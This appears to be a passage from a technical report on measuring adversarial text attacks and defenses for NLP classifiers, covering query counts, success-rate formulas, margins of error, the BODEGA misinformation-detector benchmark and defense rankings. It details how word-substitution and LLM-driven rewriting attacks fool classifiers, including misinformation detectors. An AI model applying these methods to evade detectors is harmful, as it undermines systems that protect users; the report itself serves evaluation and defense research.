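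A search space where every search method does about equally well can still be useful for measuring a classifier's robustness. If several thorough searches agree on 21.8 percent, that figure is probably close to the true share of reviews with a permitted adversarial example. Comparing search methods, however, requires a space in which the searches can fail.

### Two results for the same genetic search

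The two papers report different results for the genetic search. Against BERT on MR in the embedding space, Yoo and colleagues report a success rate of 21.8 percent and 516 queries, while Berger and colleagues report 19.4 percent and 2,659 queries. The workshop proceedings version of Yoo and colleagues' benchmark paper has the same figures, so a correction between versions cannot explain the difference.

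Most of the other rows match, which suggests that the victim model, the reviews and the method of averaging were the same. Random variation is also unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in queries. The PWWS results differ between the papers too, even though PWWS makes no random choices.

One possible cause is an option in TextAttack that stops the genetic search when no candidate improves the score. The option is off by default. If Yoo and colleagues switched it on and Berger and colleagues did not, the second group would have used more queries. But its success rate should also have been at least as high, and it was 2.4 points lower. The option could therefore explain the difference in queries but not the difference in success rate, and the cause remains unknown.

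Beam search needs fewer queries than the genetic search under either result. A beam of eight needs 175 queries in this search space, while the genetic search needs either three or fifteen times as many and succeeds no more often. It is harder to decide which of the two figures to quote as the number of queries a genetic attack needs.

### Success at a given budget

An attacker with a query budget needs to know how many inputs an attack can flip before the budget runs out. For a budget of B queries, this is:

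S(B) = (inputs flipped with at most B queries) / (inputs attacked)

The success rate under an unlimited budget is only the end point of the curve S(B), which gives the success rate for each query budget B. Researchers can often draw the whole curve from a single unlimited run by recording how many queries each success took. If the attack changes its behaviour to suit the budget, however, each budget needs its own run.

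Ranking words before changing them raises the minimum number of queries an attack needs to succeed. An attack that tries words in random order can succeed on its second query, after one for the original text. Deletion ranking first uses one query per word, so it needs at least 217 queries to succeed on an average IMDB review of 215 words.

Yoo and colleagues plotted attack success for budgets of up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and up to 3,000 on MR and SNLI. Random order and gradient ranking lead at first because they use no queries for ranking. Placeholder and deletion ranking beat random order at all but the smallest budgets. On Yelp and MR, greedy and beam search eventually pass the ranked methods, so the best search method depends on the budget.

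On SNLI, ranking words often doesn't help. In the embedding space, greedy search averages 7 queries against BERT and succeeds 19.8 percent of the time, while deletion ranking averages 22 queries and succeeds 18.5 percent of the time. When words have fewer than one permitted replacement on average, trying every replacement takes fewer queries than ranking the words. In the larger HowNet space, greedy search takes 77 queries, compared with 47 for deletion ranking.

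According to TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference*, the default query budget is infinite. A paper that does not mention a budget may therefore be reporting results with unlimited queries, even if its authors are interested in attacks on commercial services.

### What a query count includes

Yoo and colleagues average their query counts over successful attacks only. This leaves out the inputs on which the search tried everything and failed, which may be the most expensive ones. Suppose an attack succeeds on 34 of 100 reviews with 189 queries each, roughly the result for deletion ranking on Yelp in the embedding space, and uses 300 queries on each of the 66 failures (an invented figure). The same run then has three possible costs:

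- 189 queries per successful attack
- 262 queries per attacked review
- 771 queries spent for each adversarial example found

Averaging query counts over successful attacks alone can also make a better search look worse. If it succeeds on difficult inputs where another search fails, those inputs raise its average but are missing from the other's. Comparing query counts only on inputs where both searches succeed would avoid this.

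Genetic search and PSO can easily produce the same text more than once. TextAttack caches the victim model's outputs by default, so it doesn't run the model again on a repeated text. Someone paying for each call could do the same, so a paper should state whether a repeated text counts as a new query.

Some attacks also rely on work that the query count does not include. BufferSearch records which replacements lowered the score in each text it attacks. For later texts, it uses a statistical test to drop replacements that have had little effect. It needed 32.6 percent fewer queries than TextFooler on average, but the number needed for any one review depends on which reviews came before it. An attacker with only one text to alter would have no earlier records to use.

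### One search in four search spaces

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, followed the advice of Yoo and colleagues and compared their new search with each older attack in that attack's own search space. Their search saves queries when it ranks the words. It multiplies two scores for each word:

- The first comes from a separate model that the attacker has trained on other data. This model gives a weight to every word in one pass, without any call to the victim model.
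- The second estimates how much a replacement could lower the victim model's score. The attack encodes the text with each possible replacement, sorts the resulting vectors into groups of similar ones, and queries the victim model with one text from each group.

The grouping uses locality-sensitive hashing, a method that gives similar vectors the same short code. The code has five bits, so each word has at most 32 groups. If ten replacements fall into three groups, the attack makes three queries instead of ten.

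The table shows the results against BERT on IMDB.

| Search space taken from | Success, original search (%) | Queries, original search | Success, new search (%) | Queries, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSO | 99.0 | 81,351 | 97.4 | 737 |
| Genetic attack | 66.3 | 7,945 | 71.1 | 379 |
| PWWS | 97.5 | 1,584 | 96.4 | 563 |
| TextFooler | 98.8 | 1,130 | 98.4 | 750 |

The new search's success rate against the same classifier ranges from 71.1 to 98.4 percent, depending only on which search space it uses. If Maheshwary and colleagues had run it in TextFooler's space and compared it with the genetic attack run in the genetic attack's own space, they would have found an advantage of 32 points, rather than the 4.8 points found when both use the same space.

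Their search spaces do not exactly match the originals. For example, they list no word-similarity threshold for TextFooler and add a part-of-speech check to PWWS. However, both searches in each row follow the same rules, as the comparison requires.

The reduction in queries depends on text length. Maheshwary and colleagues report that their attack uses at least 33 percent fewer queries than TextFooler, which is about right for BERT on IMDB and Yelp. On MNLI, whose texts average ten words, the count falls only from 113 to 100, or 12 percent. They also report that their attack is 50 percent faster than earlier ones while using 75 percent fewer queries, so the number of queries is only a rough guide to running time.

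They also tested random order in PWWS's search space against BERT. On IMDB, random order succeeded 90.5 percent of the time and changed 13.3 percent of the words, while their ranking succeeded 96.4 percent of the time and changed 7.5 percent. When a search space allows many substitutions, a poor replacement order may affect the number of words changed more than the success rate.

The same searches compare very differently when queries are limited. With 1,000 queries per review, the new search fooled the classifiers on at least 200 more IMDB reviews out of 500 than the best older attack did. With no limit, its success rate against BERT was about one percentage point below PWWS's.

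Query counts from different papers are hard to combine even when the attack has the same name. Against BERT on IMDB, Maheshwary and colleagues report 1,584 queries for PWWS and 1,130 for TextFooler, while Lv and colleagues report 3,241 and 694. PWWS needs 1.4 times as many queries as TextFooler in the first paper and 4.7 times as many in the second. Maheshwary and colleagues average over successful attacks only, but their constraints and victim model could also have contributed to the difference.

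### Attacks that see only the label

All the searches described so far use the victim model's scores. Many services return only a label, so the attacker cannot tell whether a replacement brought the text closer to a different prediction.

The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) first replaces words at random until the label changes. It then restores as many original words as it can without losing the new label. Finally, a genetic search with a population of 30 and up to 100 rounds looks for versions that are more similar to the original and still have the wrong label.

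The paper reports better results for its attack, which does not use the model's scores, than for attacks that do. It reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 7.4 percent, compared with 11.5 percent under TextFooler. But the two attacks have different search spaces, because TextFooler rejects candidates below a USE similarity threshold, whereas the paper's attack tries to maximize similarity without requiring a minimum. The paper's results also include the 2018 figure of 97.0 percent for the genetic attack on IMDB.

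Maheshwary and colleagues call their setting "highly restricted". This is true of the information the attacker receives, but they set no query budget and their results do not include query counts. Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *TextHoaxer*, criticize earlier label-only attacks for assuming that the victim model allows unlimited queries, and design their own attack for a tight budget.

A more recent label-only attack, described in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026), allows only ten queries. It targets systems that look up evidence and judge whether a claim is true. One language model rewrites the claim and another revises the instructions for the next attempt. Every attempt uses one query, even if the rewrite fails the check on its meaning.

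The budgets in these studies differ by a factor of up to 2,000:

| Study | What the attacker sees | Queries allowed per input |
|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | Scores | Up to 20,000 on Yelp; up to 3,000 on MR and SNLI |
| Maheshwary and colleagues (2021) | Scores | Up to 2,500 on IMDB and Yelp |
| Lv and colleagues | Scores | 30 to 750 on MR; 100 to 2,500 on IMDB and Yelp |
| Maheshwary and colleagues (2020) | Label only | No limit given; up to 100 rounds |
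| Bethany and colleagues | Label only | 10 |

Some methods cannot work within the smallest query budgets. Neither TextFooler nor BufferSearch can finish ranking the words of an average IMDB review with 100 queries, and deletion ranking cannot finish ranking the words of a ten-word sentence with ten.

Bethany and colleagues report success rates of 20 to 40 percent against three systems built on large language models, and 97 percent against an older system. TextFooler and other word-level or character-level attacks reached at most 3.9 percent on the modern systems. These attacks need scores, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on substitute models and tested the resulting texts on the real targets. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison asymmetric.

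The search space also differs, since their attack can rewrite the whole sentence while most of the others replace or misspell individual words. Even without repeatedly revising its instructions, it succeeded 15 to 36 percent of the time on the modern systems. Revision added about 10 percentage points against the most robust of them, so most of the advantage over the older attacks comes from being able to rewrite whole sentences and from access to the real target.

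## Calculating success rates and sampling error

One attack run can yield several success rates, depending on which inputs the researcher counts. The TextAttack documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes a run of DeepWordBug on 200 short film reviews. The victim model, an LSTM, labelled 157 correctly before the attack, and TextAttack skipped the other 43. The attack changed the model's label on 128 of the 157 and failed on 29.

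| Quantity | Calculation | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, correctly classified inputs only | 128/157 | 81.5 |
| Success rate, all inputs | 128/200 | 64.0 |
| Accuracy under attack, all inputs | 29/200 | 14.5 |
| Accuracy under attack, correctly classified inputs only | 29/157 | 18.5 |

### Which inputs count

Let A be the clean accuracy (the accuracy before the attack) and B the accuracy under attack, both measured on the same inputs. If only correctly classified inputs count,

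success rate = (A − B) / A.

If all inputs count,

success rate = A − B.

Multiplying the first rate by A gives the second, so the two differ greatly when the classifier is inaccurate. They differ by 17.5 percentage points for the LSTM above, which classified 78.5 percent of the reviews correctly.

A paper's definition of success rate may not show which formula its authors used. In their benchmark of defenses, Li and colleagues define it as the number of successes divided by the number of "all texts attempted", which suggests A − B. For an undefended BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, they report a clean accuracy of 92.1 percent and an accuracy under attack of 10.3 percent. The difference is 81.8 points, but their table gives a success rate of 88.8 percent, which is 81.8/92.1. They evidently left out the reviews that BERT had already misclassified. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for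 Trustworthy AI* gives a similar and equally ambiguous formula, successful attacks over total attempts.

The conversion is exact only if A and B are measured on the same inputs. Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but accuracy under attack on 1,000 random texts. On AG News, their accuracies of 94.5 and 19.1 percent convert to a success rate of 79.8 percent, but they list 79.6 percent in their table, probably because BERT did slightly worse on the sampled texts than on the full set.

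Using A − B to compare classifiers can be misleading. Suppose an attack cuts one classifier's accuracy from 90 to 45 percent and another's from 70 to 35. The attack flips half of the correct predictions in both cases, but A − B is 45 points for the first classifier and 35 for the second. The second looks more robust only because it made fewer correct predictions before the attack.

Some researchers also count flips on inputs that the classifier had already misclassified. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduces BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation detectors. Its untargeted version counts any change of prediction as a success. Because the detectors have only two labels, an attack that changes a wrong prediction to the right one also counts as a success. BODEGA is built on OpenAttack, whose evaluation code likewise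 divides by the total number of inputs it receives, including misclassified ones. A user who wants (A − B)/A has to remove the misclassified inputs first.

Separate names would prevent some of this confusion. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing image models, uses "robust performance" for results on all samples and "adversarial performance" for results on only those the model originally got right.

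Readers can sometimes work out the denominator of a success rate from its decimals. Yoo and colleagues attacked 500 MR reviews, and all 60 success rates they report for MR are multiples of 0.2 percent, as division by 500 would produce. Their highest rate against an LSTM is 89.0 percent. If they had drawn 500 reviews at random, skipped the misclassified ones and still divided by 500, the rate could not have exceeded the LSTM's accuracy, which was 78.5 percent for the LSTM in TextAttack's example. They therefore probably attacked 500 reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

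### Averages over successful attacks

A failed attack produces no adversarial example, so researchers average the modification rate and the similarity score over successful attacks only. As with query counts, this makes an attack that succeeds only on easy inputs look better than it is.

Take an invented set of 100 reviews, of which 60 are easy to attack and 40 are hard:

| | Easy reviews | Hard reviews | Average words changed |
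|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | Flips 60, changing 5% of words | Flips none | 5.0% |
| Attack Q | Flips 60, changing 4% of words | Flips 30, changing 20% of words | 9.3% |

Attack Q changes fewer words on every review that both attacks flip, but its average number of changed words is almost twice as high because of the 30 additional reviews it flips.

When Yoo and colleagues measured the quality of adversarial examples, they avoided this problem by including only inputs that every search method had attacked successfully. Differences between methods therefore cannot come from some being measured on harder inputs. For BERT on Yelp with counter-fitted embeddings, beam search with a width of eight changed 3.2 percent of the words in these reviews, deletion ranking 6.9 percent and random order 8.2 percent.

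Restricting the comparison to shared inputs leaves out those that the weakest method cannot defeat. Random order succeeded on 29.9 percent of the Yelp reviews in this search space, so the comparison covers at most that share and does not show how much the better methods change harder reviews. Adding another weak method to the study would shrink the shared set further.

Selection may also explain part of a result from Morris and colleagues. TextFooler's search changed an average of 18.9 percent of the words under its own constraints and 11.1 percent under the strict constraints of TFAdjusted. The first average covers about nine-tenths of the attacked reviews and the second about one-tenth, probably those that needed the fewest changes.

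The toolkits differ in which inputs they include when averaging queries. OpenAttack includes all inputs, even those where the attack failed. TextAttack's documentation reports an average of 32.7 queries over 157 "successful attacks" in the DeepWordBug run, but 157 is the number of attempts and only 128 succeeded, so it is not entirely clear which inputs the average covers.

### Margins of error

An attack on 1,000 reviews gives only an estimate of the success rate on all reviews of that kind. If the measured rate is p and the researcher attacked n randomly chosen inputs, the approximate 95 percent margin of error is

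1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin is widest when p is 50 percent:

- 100 inputs: 9.8 points either way
- 500 inputs: 4.4 points
- 1,000 inputs: 3.1 points

Halving the margin requires four times as many inputs. In the formula, n is the number of inputs in the rate's denominator. If a researcher samples 1,000 reviews and the classifier gets 860 right, n for (A − B)/A is 860, so the margin is 3.3 points rather than 3.1.

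The approximation is inaccurate near 0 and 100 percent. TextAttack's developers reported that TextFooler succeeded on 100 out of 100 IMDB reviews, for which the formula gives a margin of error of zero. But the true rate could well be below 100 percent. If it were 97 percent, the attack would still succeed on all 100 reviews about 5 percent of the time.

For a difference between two rates from separate samples, the margin combines both errors:

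1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

Morris and colleagues give no margins of error for their comparison of TextFooler's search with the genetic search on 1,000 MR reviews. The margins in this table were calculated for this report from their published rates.

| Constraints | TextFooler's search (%) | Genetic search (%) | Difference (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFAdjusted | 10.6 | 12.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
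| TextFooler | 91.1 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Under the strict constraints, the difference is smaller than its margin of error, so these totals alone do not show that the genetic search is better. Under the loose constraints, the difference is too large to attribute to chance. If the rates cover only the roughly 860 reviews that BERT classified correctly, the margins grow to 3.0 and 2.4 points, but both conclusions still hold.

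### Two attacks on the same inputs

The calculation above treats the two samples as independent, which ignores useful information if both searches attacked the same reviews. Some reviews are easier than others for any attack. A shared sample that happens to contain many easy reviews raises both success rates equally, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the reviews on which the two searches had different outcomes. Let b be the number of reviews that only TextFooler's search flipped and c the number that only the genetic search flipped. If the two searches were equally good, each of these reviews would be equally likely to fall in either group.

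Under the strict constraints, the totals are 106 and 120 successes out of 1,000, so c − b = 14. Many combinations of b and c fit these totals, and they lead to different conclusions:

- If b = 0 and c = 14, the genetic search flipped everything that TextFooler's search did and 14 reviews more. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 8,000 times.
- If b = 40 and c = 54, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time.

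The first case seems more likely here, because both searches explore the same small space and the genetic search explores it more thoroughly. The 1.4-point gap may therefore be real, even though the unpaired calculation cannot confirm it. Finding out requires the outcome for each review, which a table of success rates does not include.

Even a paired test leaves out the uncertainty from the genetic search's random choices. Running the search again on the same reviews with a different random seed could change which predictions it flips.

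### Text length, subsets and retrained classifiers

Sampling error covers only the random variation between samples drawn from one collection of texts. The success rate can differ in another collection, for example because its texts are longer and can be altered in far more ways.

Li and colleagues think this is probably why their classifiers were less robust on IMDB, where reviews average 208 words, than on AG News, where stories average 44. TextFooler's success rate against undefended BERT was 88.8 percent on IMDB and 79.6 percent on AG News. The attack could change only 10 percent of the words on IMDB, compared with 30 percent on AG News, but this still allowed about 21 changes in an average review and 13 in an average story. The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because IMDB is a sentiment task and AG News is a topic task.

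Longer texts are not always easier to attack. Przybyła and colleagues found that Twitter threads about rumours were the hardest to attack of the four kinds of text they tested, even though the threads are long. They suggest that each post in a thread carries some evidence about credibility, so an attack has to change many posts.

Researchers often cut down the data to save computing time. Hauser and colleagues kept only short Yelp reviews, partly because one of the training methods they wanted to compare would otherwise have been much harder to run. The reviews they kept average 46 words. The main text gives the limit as fewer than 80 words and the appendix as 80 words or less, so someone rebuilding the subset cannot tell whether to include reviews of exactly 80 words. They did not test the longer reviews, so their results do not show how much excluding them changed the success rates.

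Filtering by label can also affect results. BODEGA's targeted version uses only misinformation that the classifier has correctly detected, since a real attacker would want to disguise it. Against BERT on the rumour threads, the best attack scored 0.20 in the untargeted version and 0.39 in the targeted one, on BODEGA's scale from 0 to 1. Against a larger model on partisan news, the best score was 0.45 in the untargeted version and 0.31 in the targeted one. The best attack may not be the same in both versions, but the choice of subset clearly affects the score and can raise or lower it.

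The victim model's training also affects the rate. Morris et al. and Hauser et al. ran the same TextFooler recipe on AG News, but their success rates differed by 5.5 points. With 1,000 stories in each run, sampling error would explain a gap of only about 3.3 points, so the two copies of BERT probably differed too. This is a reason to publish the exact trained model, or checkpoint.

A "±" in a table may cover only one of these sources of variation. Hauser and colleagues tested a defense that swaps words at random before classifying a text, and reported that it cut TextFooler's success rate on AG News to 3.93 ± 0.41 percent. The 0.41 is the standard deviation over ten runs of the defense. It does not include the effect of retraining the classifier or the error from sampling about 950 correctly classified stories, which adds a standard error of about 0.6 points.

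### Combining success and similarity in one score

Success rates are hard to compare when attacks have different similarity thresholds. BODEGA sets no threshold and gives each altered text a score for how close it is to the original:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the prediction changed and 0 if it did not. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to estimate how close two sentences are in meaning. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer text. The benchmark averages the score over all inputs, including failures, which count as 0.

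The product can hide large differences between attacks. These results are averages over four classifiers:

| Task | Attack | BODEGA score | Predictions changed (%) | Semantic similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | BAE | 0.36 | 60 | 0.61 | 589 |
| Partisan news | PWWS | 0.37 | 79 | 0.48 | 2,052 |
| Propaganda | BERT-Attack | 0.46 | 72 | 0.69 | 76 |
| Propaganda | Genetic attack | 0.49 | 84 | 0.65 | 887 |

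BAE and PWWS have almost the same score on partisan news, although PWWS changes far more predictions and BAE's texts stay closer to the originals. On propaganda, the genetic attack ranks first but needs almost 12 times as many queries as BERT-Attack, and the score does not include query counts.

Character similarity also favours small edits over paraphrases. A paraphrase that fooled the classifier would score only 0.36 if it had a semantic similarity of 0.9 and a character similarity of 0.4.

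Even high-scoring adversarial texts can change the original meaning. Przybyła and colleagues inspected the 20 highest-scoring BERT-Attack texts for each task, 80 in all, and judged that 14 had changed the meaning so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of the 14 were rumour threads. One propaganda example they describe as good quality changes "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left". The label probably still applies because the loaded word "hysteria" remains, but the change reverses the connection between the two halves of the sentence.

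A BODEGA score is also easy to mistake for a success rate. Przybyła and colleagues write that DeepWordBug works in 25 percent of cases on partisan news, but their table shows that it changed 33 percent of predictions and had a BODEGA score of 0.25.

The score is also used outside the original benchmark. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry to a shared task that used it to evaluate attacks. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) uses it too, and notes that its three parts can be read separately. If papers report these parts and the query count alongside the total, readers who care more about preserving meaning than about success can rank the attacks differently.

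## Comparing defenses under the same attacks

A defense is a change to a classifier, or to its training, that should make attacks fail more often. Researchers who propose one usually report the classifier's accuracy under attack with and without it. For years these figures were of little use for choosing between defenses, because each paper set up its attack differently. Li and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that defense papers differed in where the attack got its synonyms, how many words it could change and how many queries it could make. Most papers also tested their defenses against very few attacks, and a defense that stops one attack may do little against another.

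Their benchmark tests ten published defenses and one of their own, all applied to BERT, against the same attacker.

### One attacker for every defense

Li and colleagues used TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack on 1,000 texts each from AG News and IMDB. They imposed the same four limits on all three attacks:

- The altered text must have a USE similarity of at least 0.84 to the original (it is unclear whether this is a cosine or an angular similarity).
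- The attack may consider at most 50 candidates for each word.
- It may change at most 30 percent of the words on AG News and 10 percent on IMDB.
- It may make at most 50 queries per word of the input, which is 2,200 for an average news story and 10,400 for an average IMDB review.

Li and colleagues used accuracy curves to choose limits on the number of candidate replacements per word and the percentage of words an attack could change. They ran five attacks on an undefended BERT and plotted its accuracy as they loosened one limit at a time. The published version of their paper shows curves for 10 to 70 candidates per word. Accuracy fell as the number rose but barely changed beyond 50, so they chose 50. They chose the caps on changed words from similar curves, which run from 10 to 50 percent on AG News and from 2 to 14 percent on IMDB.

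A flat curve means that a looser limit would help the attacker little against undefended BERT. A defended model's accuracy might still keep falling as the limit loosens, and the curve does not show whether the altered texts keep their meaning. The caps also served to exclude attacks that change every word in a sentence, which Li and colleagues call "too difficult" for defenses to resist.

Limits on an attack can raise defenses' scores and also change which defense scores highest. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran TextFooler on IMDB without a 10 percent cap on changed words. Under attack, BERT classified 1.6 percent of the reviews correctly, and only 4.5 percent with one version of their defense. But TextFooler had to change an average of 17.2 percent of the words to fool the defended model, compared with 10.2 percent for the ordinary one. A 10 percent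 cap would probably have stopped many more attacks on the defended model, making the defense look much better.

That might be a fair verdict, since a review is less likely to keep its meaning when a sixth of its words are replaced. But the measured benefit depends on the cap. Curves for each defended model, not only for undefended BERT, would show whether the ranking holds at other caps.

The query budget limits some attacks more than others. TextFooler can use at most about 51 queries per word, so a budget of 50 per word almost never stops it. Against undefended BERT on AG News, it used an average of 317 of the roughly 2,200 queries allowed. Li and colleagues also tried the genetic attack and PSO, but dropped them because they were slow and did poorly within the budget. All three attacks in the benchmark therefore use a greedy search, and a defense could rank well by disrupting that kind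 of search in particular.

### The ranking on AG News

The table gives results for seven of the twelve models. The last three columns show accuracy under attack in percent.

| Defense | How it works | Accuracy before attack (%) | TextFooler, AG News | BERT-Attack, AG News | TextFooler, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial data augmentation | Adds adversarial examples to the training data | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 19.0 |
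| FreeLB | Shifts word vectors during training | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 |
| DNE | Trains on points between a word's vector and those of its synonyms | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 28.0 |
| SAFER | Combines predictions for copies with random synonyms | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 39.5 |
| RanMASK | Combines predictions for copies with random words hidden | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 22.0 |
| FreeLB++ | FreeLB with larger shifts | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 45.3 |

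(The accuracy before attack is for AG News.)

FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own method, leads by a wide margin under TextFooler. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, it ranks seventh of the eleven defenses, slightly behind FreeLB, the method it was meant to improve. RanMASK ranks first there, 7.7 points ahead of FreeLB++, which is more than sampling error would explain. On IMDB, FreeLB++ ranks first under all three attacks. Data augmentation ranks second under TextFooler on AG News, but it has an advantage because the defender must know the attack in advance to generate the examples.

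The difference between FreeLB and FreeLB++ is a matter of settings. Both belong to a family of methods that attack the word vectors during training instead of the words. If X stands for a text's word vectors, y for its correct label and L for the loss (a measure of the classifier's error), training looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even under the worst small shift δ:

minimize over θ the average of: max L(f_θ(X + δ), y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

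The method approximates the worst shift by changing δ in steps of size α, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and shortens δ to length ε if it grows longer. FreeLB++ removes this limit and takes more steps, 30 on AG News. After t steps the shift can be as long as tα, so the number of steps determines how far training can reach from the original text.

PGD-K, a simpler member of the family, benefits from the same change. It scored 24.8 percent under TextFooler in the main comparison. In a separate experiment, increasing ε from 0.01 to 1 raised its score from 21.8 to 45.2 percent, well above RanMASK. Li and colleagues mostly ran the older defenses with the settings in their original papers, so the main ranking partly compares a method tuned for robustness with methods that were not.

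The benchmark also failed to reproduce one published advantage. Si and colleagues augment the training data with adversarial examples and also train on blends of two texts, made by averaging the model's internal representations of them. On AG News with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, blending raised accuracy under TextFooler from 44.6 percent with augmentation alone to as much as 56.3 percent. In the benchmark, which used BERT, accuracy was 38.6 percent with augmentation alone and 37.5 percent with blending added.

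### Defenders who know the attacker's synonyms

DNE, SAFER and a third defense, ASCC, prepare the classifier for synonyms, so they need a list of them. In earlier papers the defender often used the same list as the attacker. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because a defender cannot dictate which synonyms an attacker will use. In their main comparison, the attacker's list comes from counter-fitted embeddings and the defender's from ordinary ones. They then reran the three defenses with the attacker's list:

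| Defense | Accuracy under TextFooler, own list (%) | Accuracy under TextFooler, attacker's list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 46.6 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 44.9 |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 39.0 |

With its own list, SAFER does about as well as FreeLB. With the attacker's list, it would beat RanMASK and data augmentation and rank second to FreeLB++. A paper that gave a defense the attacker's list and compared it with one that uses no list would therefore credit the first defense with 11 to 16 points that come from knowing the attacker's list.

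Even when the attacker and defender use separate synonym lists, the lists overlap. About 70 percent of the words in the defender's list also appear in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contains 73 percent of the defender's synonyms. A classifier's protection depends on the reverse figure, the share of the attacker's synonyms that the defender has prepared for, which Li and colleagues do not report. Repeating the test with two less similar lists might reveal even weaker defenses.

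Some of these methods are certified defenses, which can prove that no combination of listed synonyms will change a prediction. Using the list is legitimate for this purpose, because the proof has to refer to a particular list. The proof does not cover words outside that list.

### Votes instead of scores

SAFER and RanMASK classify many randomly altered copies of a text (100 on AG News) and combine the results. They can average the copies' logits, which are the raw scores a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities. Or they can let each copy vote for a label and report the share of votes as the probability. The choice has a huge effect on accuracy under TextFooler:

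| Defense | Averaged logits (%) | Votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9 | 47.9 |

Voting withholds information from the attack. It does not make the ensemble a better classifier, since accuracy on unaltered texts is the same with votes as with averaged scores. Suppose a replacement lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.80 in every copy. The averaged score drops by the same amount, so TextFooler keeps the replacement and adds others to it. With votes, all 100 copies still choose the correct label, so the reported probability is 1 before and after. Deleting a word usually doesn't change the reported probability either, which makes the importance ranking useless. The attack has to find, by chance, a replacement that flips many copies at once.

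This also explains why voting helps least when RanMASK hides 90 percent of the words. With so little text visible, the masked copies probably disagree more often, so changing a word shifts the vote share, and the attack can use that shift to guide its search.

Li and colleagues attribute the gain from voting to this loss of signal and recommend averaged logits for comparing defenses. A real service could return only votes, which would hinder an attacker who relied on scores. But attacks that need only the label already existed, and an attacker with a copy of the model could search using averaged logits, then submit the resulting texts to the voting version. Until someone tries such attacks, the 78.6 percent figure reflects TextFooler's weakness against voting more than SAFER's robustness.

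(The same experiment has a column for TextBugger, but its figure for undefended BERT, 27.2 percent, is the one that the main results give for BERT-Attack. The TextFooler column matches the main results.)

### Classifiers that are too sure of themselves

A single classifier can also deprive an attack of useful feedback if its probabilities hardly ever change. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed that this explains most of the apparent success of some defenses. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right 90 percent of the time when it gives a probability of 90 percent. It is miscalibrated if its confidence is systematically too high or too low.

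Confidence can be changed without changing a single prediction. A classifier turns its logits l₁, l₂, … into probabilities with the formula

P(label c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T),

where the temperature T is normally 1. Take two labels whose logits differ by 4, and a replacement that narrows the gap to 3. The probability of the correct label changes as follows:

| Temperature | Before the replacement | After the replacement |
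|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.953 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.50100 | 0.50075 |

At T = 0.1, both probabilities equal 1 to twelve decimal places, so the attack cannot detect that the replacement helped. The label still flips at the same point, when the gap reaches zero, so all the adversarial examples remain, but the search can no longer find them.

Raina and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa, another successor to BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes (also known as MR), a collection of short film reviews. Lowering the temperature of an ordinary model increased its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8 to 54.4 percent. Raising the temperature to make the model extremely unsure increased accuracy only to 21.0 percent.

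Training can accidentally have the same effect as changing the temperature, which nobody would present as a defense. Raina and colleagues tried DDi-AT, a training method that had shown promise for image classifiers, and found that it gave an average confidence of 99.97 percent on unaltered reviews. They traced this to a step that normalizes gradients, then added that step to other training methods.

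They propose undoing the miscalibration before attacking. The evaluator chooses the temperature that makes the model's probabilities best fit a set of labelled texts, attacks the rescaled model, and then tests the resulting texts on the original model. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler.

| Model | Attacked as it is (%) | Attacked after calibration (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, temperature lowered afterwards | 54.4 | 17.8 |
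| Ordinary training with normalized gradients | 47.2 | 18.8 |
| DDi-AT | 56.5 | 18.4 |
| PGD with normalized gradients | 58.0 | 17.7 |
| ASCC with normalized gradients | 54.3 | 15.1 |

After calibration, every model is within 3 points of the undefended 17.8 percent. The results for PWWS and DeepWordBug follow the same pattern.

This kind of calibration failed on the extremely unsure model, whose accuracy under attack stayed at 21.9 percent. For such cases, Raina and colleagues search directly for the temperature at which an attack does the most damage, which lowered accuracy to 17.8 percent. The search takes much longer because every temperature requires a new round of attacks, so they recommend simple calibration as the minimum for any evaluation. Both methods need the model's logits. Researchers testing their own defense have these, but the requirement may be an obstacle for an outsider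 who sees only rounded probabilities.

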